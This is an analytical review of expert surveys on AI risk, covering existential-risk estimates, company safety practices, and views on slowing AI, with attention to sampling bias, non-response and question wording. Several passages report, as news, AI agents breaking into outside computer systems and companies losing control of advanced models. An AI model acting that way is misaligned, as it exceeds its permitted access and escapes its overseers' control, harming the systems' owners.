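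The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and all of them lay between 5 and 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so these figures cover every cause. One respondent attributed most of their estimate to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

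The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates.

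Of the 59 respondents, 43 favoured more work to prevent humans from using AI to take over. Work on "better futures", which aims to improve how well things go if humanity survives, averaged +0.51 on the scale from −2 to +2. Among the sub-fields, advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest, while technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14. One respondent wanted a category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it "much more".

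Readers of the results soon objected to treating this group as a guide to expert opinion. One commented that people who think AGI is a long way off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about present-day harms are unlikely to attend such a summit. With fewer of both, the average respondent would be more worried than the average expert and would expect AGI sooner. The organisers had already warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who think these risks deserve dedicated attention.

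Attendance can select respondents even more strongly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed questionnaires both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was already 50 percent before it and rose to 70 percent afterwards.

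The evidence of distortion in timelines is mixed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security professionals, and 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032. This is close to the summit's answer, even though the two groups have quite different careers. But 93 percent of the professionals had also worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the agreement is weak evidence about experts who pay less attention to AI. A commenter contrasted the summit with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. The commenter estimated from a graph that the middle half of the researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is more demanding than automating 90 percent of roles, which may explain part of the difference.

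Another critic thought the organisers had selected for a particular outlook within the field. The critic associated it with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended essays by well-known members of the community that urged more attention to the risk of humans using AI to take over, and that risk then ranked first in the poll.

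An organiser conceded that the first point was fair for an event about existential risk but thought the critic overstated the essays' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and many people probably answered before reading them, though the organiser did not have full data on this. A simple check would be to compare the answers that arrived before the essays went online with those that arrived afterwards.

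A further objection was about averaging. One commenter listed five schools of thought with distinct views on existential risk:

- the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study the social and political side of AI safety, or how many AI systems interact
- the circle around Anthropic, which the commenter described as more favourable to racing

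An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. The commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would score medium on that.

The organiser replied that the results do convey a wide range of views, and the spread of risk estimates supports this. The most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, with a second cluster at 50 percent and above, so the mean of 34 percent falls between the two. But the published figures don't show whether the second cluster comes from one school of thought. Asking respondents which school they feel closest to could show this, although dividing 59 people among five schools would leave only about 12 in each.

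### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, recruited researchers regardless of their interest in existential risk. They collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, then invited 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors at random. The survey was open for a month in the summer of 2024. The team sent two reminders and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77 percent of them from people in universities or research organisations, and published the results in March 2026.

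The main finding comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Only about 3 percent of answers named existential risk. Malicious use came up in 11 percent, misuse in 10, misinformation in 9 and the effect on jobs in 7. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it.

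This 3 percent is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the summit's 25 percent, which is a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could still worry most about misuse, which is already happening.

The 3 percent also depends on how the coders defined their categories. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0 percent of answers), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding all three to existential risk gives at most 10.4 percent, about as many as malicious use alone. Combining the categories about use in the same way gives nearly 25 percent, so concerns about use still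 rank higher, but the gap is much narrower than in the headline result.

Answers also varied with beliefs about AGI. About 5 percent of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The team collected its answers in mid-2024, before AI agents began breaking into outside computer systems, so the shares may have changed since.

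Contrary to a common impression, the survey found that most people who build AI are not deeply worried about extinction. It can't show whether they think a given measure would help or harm. In another question, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, but someone who agrees could either welcome or fear a limit on training runs.

### How much non-response can hide

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Completed questionnaires came to 5.3 percent of invitations. The higher figure follows a standard formula, which *Sample characteristics* sets out for a survey of experts in five countries. The formula divides the number of people who gave complete or partial answers by that number plus everyone who refused or did not reply. Readers comparing surveys need to know which rate each one uses.

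Rethink Priorities got a far better response, with 107 answers from 229 invitations. If 20 of the 107 had called a measure harmful (a number invented for this example), that would be 19 percent of those who answered. But the views of the 122 people who did not answer are unknown. From the data alone, the share among all 229 could be anywhere from 9 percent (20 ÷ 229), if none of the 122 thinks the measure harmful, to 62 percent (142 ÷ 229), if all of them do.

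The gap between those bounds is 53 percentage points, which is the share of invitees who did not answer (122 ÷ 229). It depends only on the response rate, so a group ten times as large, with 1,070 answers from 2,290 invitations, would leave the same gap. The usual margin of error, about 7 points either way for 107 answers, is much narrower because it assumes that the people who answered are a random sample.

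The bounds are almost useless for the University College London survey. About 126 people named existential risk, so the share among all 99,516 invitees could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 percent. The upper figure is implausible. Even for existential risk to be the top worry of half the invitees, 52 percent of those who gave no answer would have to name it, compared with the 3 percent of those who answered. A true share of 2 percent or 8 percent is much more plausible, but we cannot tell from the survey which is closer.

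People may also decline to answer a survey for reasons related to their views. Those who reject its premise will rarely be counted in its results, even as sceptics. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when AI would be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the result would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

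### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to pick some non-respondents at random and press them for an answer, ideally to a single question. Suppose the researchers in the invented example choose 30 of the 122 and get replies from 24, of whom 6 call the measure harmful. The share of the 30 who consider it harmful must then be between 20 percent, if none of the 6 who still haven't replied think so, and 40 percent, if all 6 do. Applying those shares to all 122 and adding the 20 original answers of "harmful" gives 19 to 30 percent of all invitees. Allowing for chance in the selection of the 30 widens this to roughly 13 to 38 percent, which is still less than half the width of the original range.

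This works only if most of the chosen people reply. Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 non-respondents and got three answers. None of the three supported the worry that non-respondents expected advanced AI later, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers were too few for a confident conclusion. If only three of 30 people replied in the invented example, and one of them answered "harmful", the range would still run from 11 to 58 percent.

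Comparing early and late answers takes little effort, since survey software records when each one arrives. People who reply only after a second reminder may resemble those who never reply. For example, if 6 of the first 60 respondents and 14 of the last 47 call the measure harmful, the share among all respondents is 19 percent. If the 122 non-respondents resemble the late group, the share among all invitees is about 25 percent. The comparison can mislead when late respondents were just busy and non-respondents object to the survey itself. It can also mislead if news changes people's views while the survey is open. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers over eleven weeks in which Anthropic released a major new model, and they caution that respondents' views may have depended on when they answered.

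Reporting by subgroup shows whose silence matters most. Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed greatly in how often they answered and in how much danger they saw:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
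| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

Attendees of the AGI conferences made up 20 percent of the invitees but 42 percent of the respondents, and they were the most worried group. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and they thought that knowing who was asking had affected the response rates. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the overall average from 18 to about 12 percent. LEAP's organisers reweight their data in a similar way and report that their headline results do not change. Reweighting corrects only for differences between groups, so it would not remove the bias that arises if sceptics within each group are more likely to refuse.

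Missing answers to individual questions need the same treatment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 percent of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but many respondents declined to name an acceptable level and so are left out of the figure. The Clark Center Forum, which polls panels of economists, avoids this problem in its unweighted results by calculating percentages of the whole panel, including members who do not answer. Calculated that way, the invented result would be 9 percent harmful, 38 percent some other answer and 53 percent no reply.

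## Surveys on company safety practices, where most experts agree

Experts agree much more on what AI companies should do to make their systems safe than on broad goals such as slowing AI down. Muehlhauser reported very little consensus about goals in 2021. In a 2023 survey that included him as a respondent, on average, 85 percent of the panel endorsed each of 50 company practices. Surveys published in 2024 and 2025 also found a good deal of agreement. This could mean that the practices clearly do more good than harm, or it could come from how researchers worded the questions or chose the panels.

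### Three surveys from 2023 to 2025

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI give the full results of their survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and 51 answered. They drew the survey's 50 statements from companies' existing and planned practices, proposals in the literature and conversations with experts. Respondents had to rate 30 of them and could skip the other 20.

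On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed that companies should follow a given practice, and 4.6 percent disagreed. The rest were neutral or didn't know. The highest average ratings went to risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, audits of models by outsiders, safety restrictions on how people can use a model, and red teaming (having outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses). Each had 98 percent support. Notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model was the only practice without majority support (42 percent). The most disputed statement, "avoid capabilities jumps", was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. The 16.2 percent who disagreed were only six people, because the statement was optional and 37 people answered it.

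*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked specialists whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, rather than whether companies should adopt it. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and harmful bias. Of the 303 specialists invited, 76 (25 percent) completed the survey. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 percent agreement depending on the risk. No more than 9 percent of respondents thought any given measure was technically infeasible.

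In August 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Schuett also led. A threshold here is a point, set in advance, beyond which a company must do more to reduce risk. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most of the invitees came from a network of experts that advises the OECD. About 160 participants answered the first question, and about 113 answered the last.

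These respondents agreed strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of +1.56 on the scale from −2 to +2) and that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (+1.54). They firmly rejected leaving the choice of thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They disagreed on how many thresholds there should be, how to justify them and what role computing power should play. Support for basing any thresholds on the computing power used in training averaged +0.28.

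### What the agreement shows about sign

A low rating on a question about support is ambiguous, but this matters little when almost everyone endorses the practice. In 2023, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that companies should commission outside audits, and an expert who thought such audits did more harm than good would be unlikely to agree. For the average practice, at most about 15 percent of respondents can have expected harm, and two-thirds of those were neutral or undecided. The surveys therefore give some evidence that respondents think these practices do more good than harm, though the strength of that evidence depends on why they agreed.

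**The practices may simply be low-risk choices.** Many are routine in other dangerous industries, and several of Uuk and colleagues' respondents compared incident reporting to the system used in aviation. Company staff, who would have to follow the practices, also supported them more than outsiders did in 2023, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The statistical test treated ratings from the same person as independent, so the difference is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who bear none of the burden support these practices.

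But Uuk and colleagues had already filtered out many doubtful ideas. They chose measures by asking, among other things, whether each could plausibly lower risk, whether experts had recommended it before and whether it matched standard practice in risk management. A list compiled this way ought to score well. Their first list of 37 measures, which they tried out on 15 people at a conference, included a rule against capability jumps, the most disputed item of 2023, but the final list of 27 left it out.

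In written comments, experts also described ways that popular practices could backfire. Several worried that risk assessments made before training might slow innovation or be used to justify training dangerous models. Others pointed out that rewards for reporting flaws could teach people how to get round safeguards, and that staged release could create false assurance if it missed the major risks. One feared that a register of large training runs would set off a race if the information became public. Usually only one or a few people raised each worry, and these comments don't show that the practices do net harm, but they do show that calling a practice a "safe bet" is a judgement about how companies and regulators will behave.

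**The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the agreement.** Comparing the first two surveys gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether a question is about duties or effects:

| Practice | Companies should do it (2023) | It would effectively reduce risk (2024, range across four risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before deployment | 98% | 62–87% |
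| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% |

The panels and the exact descriptions differed, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But it makes sense that some people would want companies to commission audits without being confident that audits prevent, say, harm to elections.

Vague wording also helps produce agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract statements had raised agreement, and they called this "a feature, not a bug" because others could work out the details later. In the thresholds survey, for example, respondents strongly agreed (+1.47) that thresholds should be "future-proof". This can mean either that a threshold should hold up as technology changes or that regulators should update it often, so people who want a fixed rule and people who want a changing one could both agree.

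Comparing answers within a single panel gives the best evidence about the effect of wording, because the people stay the same. The thresholds survey included several statements about pausing development. Agreement averaged +0.50 for using capability thresholds, which combine what a model can do with the safeguards it needs, to decide whether to pause. It averaged +0.83 for pausing if a model exceeds such a threshold and the company has no adequate safeguards, and +1.27 for pausing if a model crosses a "red line", defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Support rose as the statements presupposed more of the danger. In 2023, 92 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the statement did not define which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

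Uuk and colleagues came closest to asking about sign, because they defined reducing a risk as reducing its total, counting both probability and severity. Their respondents could not report an increase, though, except by disagreeing. They also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions matter a great deal for measures that can go wrong. Suppose an audit lowers risk by *B* if the auditor is competent and independent, and raises it by *H* if the auditor approves everything and gives false assurance. If *p* is the chance of a good audit, the expected reduction is

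*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

Respondents were in effect told to set *p* to 1, which leaves only *B*. The audit rule lowers risk on average only if *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*). If *B* is 10 units, the rule breaks even with one good audit in three when *H* is 5, and with two in three when *H* is 20. Two experts could therefore give audits the same top rating and still disagree about whether a real audit law would help.

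Uuk and colleagues warned that agreement is not necessarily an endorsement, since they had not fully considered costs or wider effects, and that their survey might overestimate the practical impact of some measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not examine the costs or side effects of measures either. The thresholds survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and its organisers acknowledged that the questions may have implied that they are.

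**The panels also leaned towards people already in favour of safety practices.** Schuett and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged a probable bias towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, people from industry made up 17 percent of invitees but 8 percent of respondents, and the researchers thought those most concerned about AI risk might be overrepresented.

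The three surveys are also not independent of one another. Noemi Dreksler helped write the first two papers, and Lennart Heim, who helped write the first, was a respondent in the second. Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 paper. Agreement across the three surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

Still, the choice of people can't explain all of the agreement. Only 38 percent of Uuk and colleagues' respondents specialised in AI safety, and the others worked on subjects such as elections, discrimination and biological weapons. The thresholds panel, which was spread fairly evenly across universities, government, business and civil society, showed that experts will reject statements they dislike, but the 2023 list had few such statements. The choice and wording of the statements probably explain more of the agreement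 than the choice of people does, though only a survey that asked supporters and sceptics the same specific questions could settle this.

### What the disputed practices have in common

Even in 2023, a few practices drew noticeable opposition. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so the last column of this table is an interpretation:

| What companies should do | Disagreed | Agreed | What is probably at stake |
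|---|---|---|---|
| Not deploy models much more capable than existing ones | 6 of 37 (16%) | 57% | Pace |
| Let researchers from other companies examine models before deployment | 6 of 39 (15%) | 59% | Secrecy |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 7 of 51 (14%) | 84% | Openness |
| Treat significant updates like new models | 7 of 51 (14%) | 80% | Cost and delay |
| Notify other companies before deployment | 5 of 38 (13%) | 42% | Secrecy |
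| Register large training runs with a government body | 5 of 51 (10%) | 78% | Government power |
| Notify a government body before deployment | 5 of 51 (10%) | 73% | Government power |

Pace only partly explains the opposition to a ban on capability jumps. Just two of 51 people disagreed that companies should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually, which is also a limit on pace. The ban is stricter, because it would stop a company from releasing a much better model even if it had good evidence that the model was safe. Commercial interest doesn't explain the opposition well either, since company staff rated the ban higher on average (0.89) than everyone else did (0.42).

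Company staff and other respondents differed more clearly on government oversight. Staff rated notifying a government body before deployment 0.55 on average, compared with 1.23 among everyone else. They were also less supportive of pausing when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36 against 1.91), but much more supportive of letting rival companies' researchers examine their models (1.22 against 0.25). None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising given the small sample.

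In the thresholds survey, too, respondents from business were less supportive than others. They slightly opposed using compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), whereas others supported it (+0.79). They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold (+0.50 against +1.33). Chance alone would produce about five gaps that look significant across 98 statements, but a similar pattern in two surveys makes the difference more believable. Respondents overall disagreed most about whether some thresholds should depend on training compute. Supporters liked that compute is easy to measure and check, while critics thought it a poor guide to risk and expected that companies could evade the thresholds, which would soon be out of date.

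In Uuk and colleagues' survey, most of the doubts were about whether a measure would work. Nine percent thought it infeasible to check customers' identities before giving them access to the riskiest models, a higher share than for any other measure. Many doubted that such checks would stop governments or people who run open models on their own computers, and some worried about privacy. Registration of training runs again raised fears about government power, and one expert worried that compute licences could be abused. All three surveys asked little about the overall speed of AI development, and experts are much more divided when researchers ask about slowing or pausing it.

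### From survey answers to laws and company policies

Companies adopted some of the practices voluntarily. According to Uuk and colleagues, leading companies made commitments to the White House in 2023 on outside red teaming and sharing information about risks. In 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks that include thresholds for intolerable risk. By August 2025, according to the thresholds survey, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained commitments along the lines of pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

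Some practices have also become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

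Strong agreement among experts has not reliably predicted what legislators require. Outside audits had 98 percent support in 2023, but California still does not require companies to have them. According to Moses, one state law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and another will require auditors to register from 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual audits. Compute thresholds divided the experts, but the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose risks to society as a whole.

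California may go further. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill. Moses writes that agencies had to make recommendations on subjects including mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown.

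There is little evidence on how the practices have worked, and much of it concerns gaps in the laws. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's system. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects. Respondents in 2024 had rated incident reporting and whistleblower protection on the assumption that the law would be well executed. Both cases show that a real law can fall short of that assumption, but neither shows that the respondents were wrong about the practices themselves.

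Moses also thinks that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. If true, this would strengthen the case for outside audits, but it is one observer's judgement and doesn't show whether audits would reduce harm. Uuk and colleagues called for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. Incident rates can mislead, because a law that makes companies report more incidents can raise the recorded number while the true number falls. A fairer test would count only incidents that outsiders can discover themselves, such as break-ins that the victims notice, and compare companies that follow a practice with similar companies that do not.

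## Surveys on slowing or pausing AI, where experts split

In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, slightly more wanted faster AI progress than slower, and about a quarter wanted no change. There are signs that opinion has since moved towards caution, though it is hard to say by how much.

### How fast researchers wanted AI to go in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

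| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Among respondents, 34.7 percent preferred slower AI progress and 38.4 percent preferred faster. That gap is too small to mean much, since about six in seven invitees did not reply. The more informative findings are that no direction had a majority and that few respondents wanted a drastic slowdown. Respondents were not given the option of stopping AI progress.

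This wording comes closer than most earlier survey questions to asking whether a change would help or harm, because respondents picked the speed they thought best for humanity. They did not have to say whether they would support a law or whether a slowdown was worth paying for.

The instruction to assume that a change in speed would affect all projects equally removes the most common objection to slowing down, which is that a careless company or a rival country would take the lead. Respondents who followed the instruction and still chose "faster" must have had some other reason, such as the diseases that better AI might help to cure, or a low estimate of the danger. Someone who chose "slower" might still oppose every slowdown that a government could actually carry out, since none would affect all projects equally. The 34.7 percent therefore measures how many researchers would like AI progress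 to be slower everywhere, and the number who would vote for a pause in one country could be much lower.

The answers about speed also don't follow simply from optimism or pessimism. In the same survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from AI able to outperform humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. A researcher can want both more of that research and faster progress in AI, for instance because more capable systems might help with the research.

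Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research who may know less about forecasting or the non-technical forces that shape AI development. This applies strongly to the question about speed, because whether an extra two years would make AI safer depends on what companies and legislatures would do with the time, and publishing a machine learning paper gives no special insight into that.

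### Criticism of the survey's framing

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarm.

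The objection is strongest against the questions about extinction. A respondent who thinks such a machine is impossible can't sensibly estimate what would happen after it arrived. The question about speed doesn't depend on the machine being possible, because anyone can have a view on whether the next five years should go faster or slower. But questions about catastrophe elsewhere in a questionnaire can make respondents think about danger, which would tend to raise the number who choose "slower".

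Grace and colleagues partly answered this criticism by giving random subsets of respondents different wordings of the same question, to measure the effect of framing. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The framing thus shifted the result by up to 13 percentage points, but a large minority saw a serious danger even under the wording that produced the lowest figure.

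They also compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But this check could not detect people who refused because they disliked the premise, as Dietterich did. If many did, the true share of researchers who prefer slower progress was probably below 34.7 percent.

### Signs of a shift since 2023

The University College London survey of summer 2024 asked about a more extreme position, that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten respondents were against this and 29 percent were for it. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, although it looks more cautious, because a person content with the current speed would also reject "as quickly as possible". In 2023, only 15.6 percent of AI Impacts respondents wanted progress to be much faster.

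A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers about the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Interviewees expressed scepticism about ways to reduce the risk. Twenty-five interviews are too few to provide reliable percentages, but they help to explain why worry about speed does not necessarily lead to support for slowing down. People may take the danger seriously and still doubt that any proposed remedy would work.

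On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable systems). Compared with the 34.7 percent in 2023, that would be a rise of at least 15 percentage points in three years.

Part of the rise is probably real. In those three years AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and some prominent people publicly changed their position. Axios describes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a leading proponent of accelerating AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. A change in who was surveyed can't explain a shift in one person's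 statements. But journalists report the changes of position that make news, so these examples don't show how many researchers have changed theirs.

We can't tell from the two percentages how far opinion shifted, because the difference in wording could account for much of the gap. "Slowing or stopping" combines two answers that people often treat very differently. When CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* separated them in a survey of Americans, far more wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. "Frontier development" is also narrower than "global AI progress". A researcher who wants better medical software soon but fears ever larger general-purpose models could have answered "faster" in 2023 and "slow down" in 2026 without changing their mind.

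Offering a middle answer can also determine whether a survey finds a majority for slowing down, even if respondents' opinions stay the same. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 26.9 percent chose "current speed". Without that option, the share for "slower" would have been 34.7 ÷ (34.7 + 38.4), or 47 percent, if they had divided between slower and faster in the same proportions as everyone else. It would have been 61.6 percent if they had all chosen "slower".

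Changing the panel can have a similar effect. In three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than those with undergraduate degrees from North America. If expectations differ by region, preferences about how fast AI should develop may as well, and a panel with more Americans or more company staff could give a different answer even if surveyed at the same time.

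AI Impacts faced this problem when it expanded its survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues had kept the wording almost unchanged, and researchers from the two original venues had similar opinions to those from the four new ones, so the earlier date was not just a result of asking different people.

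Researchers could measure the change in views about speed the same way. They would invite people who had recently published in the same six venues, then randomly assign half to answer the 2023 question word for word and half to answer the newer one. The difference between the halves would show the effect of wording. With 400 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points, so an effect of 15 points would stand out. Comparing answers to the old question with those from 2023 would show how far opinion among published researchers had moved. Some of that movement could come from newcomers to the field, and surveying the 2023 respondents again would show how much came from people changing their minds.

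### Comparing the risk with the value of American leadership

In a survey published in September 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead asked 111 national security professionals to estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe and to give the highest probability they would accept. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner compare this to the position of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and then decide whether the work should go on.

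The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which announced the results, reports that 61 percent of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This is striking because the respondents have mostly spent their careers serving American security. Shanahan and Reiner add that respondents already leaned towards caution when balancing speed and safety.

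Shanahan and Reiner present the finding as the view of "a majority of respondents", but the 61 percent is a share of only those who gave both numbers. It would amount to more than half of the whole panel of 111 only if at least 92 people gave both. People who refuse to name an acceptable chance of catastrophe may think no chance is acceptable, or may find the exercise meaningless, so it would be wrong to assume they resemble the rest.

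"At or above" also includes people whose risk estimate equals the highest risk they would accept. People tend to give round figures such as 5 or 10 percent, so many may have given the same figure for both. Counting these borderline cases among those who find the danger too great makes the group look more alarmed than it is. A separate figure for those strictly above their threshold would exclude them.

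The bigger difficulty is using the result as evidence for a slowdown. The survey compared each respondent's estimate of the risk if the United States keeps pushing ahead with the highest risk that respondent would accept. A slowdown helps only if it makes the risk lower than pushing ahead would, and respondents did not need to estimate the risk under a slowdown to be among the 61 percent.

A former defence official might put the risk at 10 percent and be willing to accept 5. Though unhappy with the present course, they will oppose an American slowdown if they think it would let a less careful Chinese programme take the lead and raise the risk to 12 percent. A colleague who gives the same two numbers but thinks a slowdown would cut the risk to 6 percent will support it, and both count towards the 61 percent.

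The finding weakens the argument for racing ahead that leadership is worth any risk, since most respondents who gave both numbers disagreed. It does not rule out the argument that losing the lead would itself make a catastrophe more likely.

All the answers predate the recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, was sure those incidents would have influenced the results. Presumably they would have raised estimates of risk, though they could also have made some officials more eager for Americans to control the strongest AI systems.

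### A letter from people inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose web page lists 1,171 signatories. A day later, Nolan (2026) gave a slightly higher number in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This is the statement mentioned earlier as a sign of support for restraint among company staff.

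They asked for something more limited than a slowdown. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" as companies come close to automating AI research, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A person could sign this and be undecided about whether anyone should use them.

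The personal comments on the statement show that people signed it for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had the milder aim of establishing common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The two might well have given different answers to a survey asking whether AI development should slow down now.

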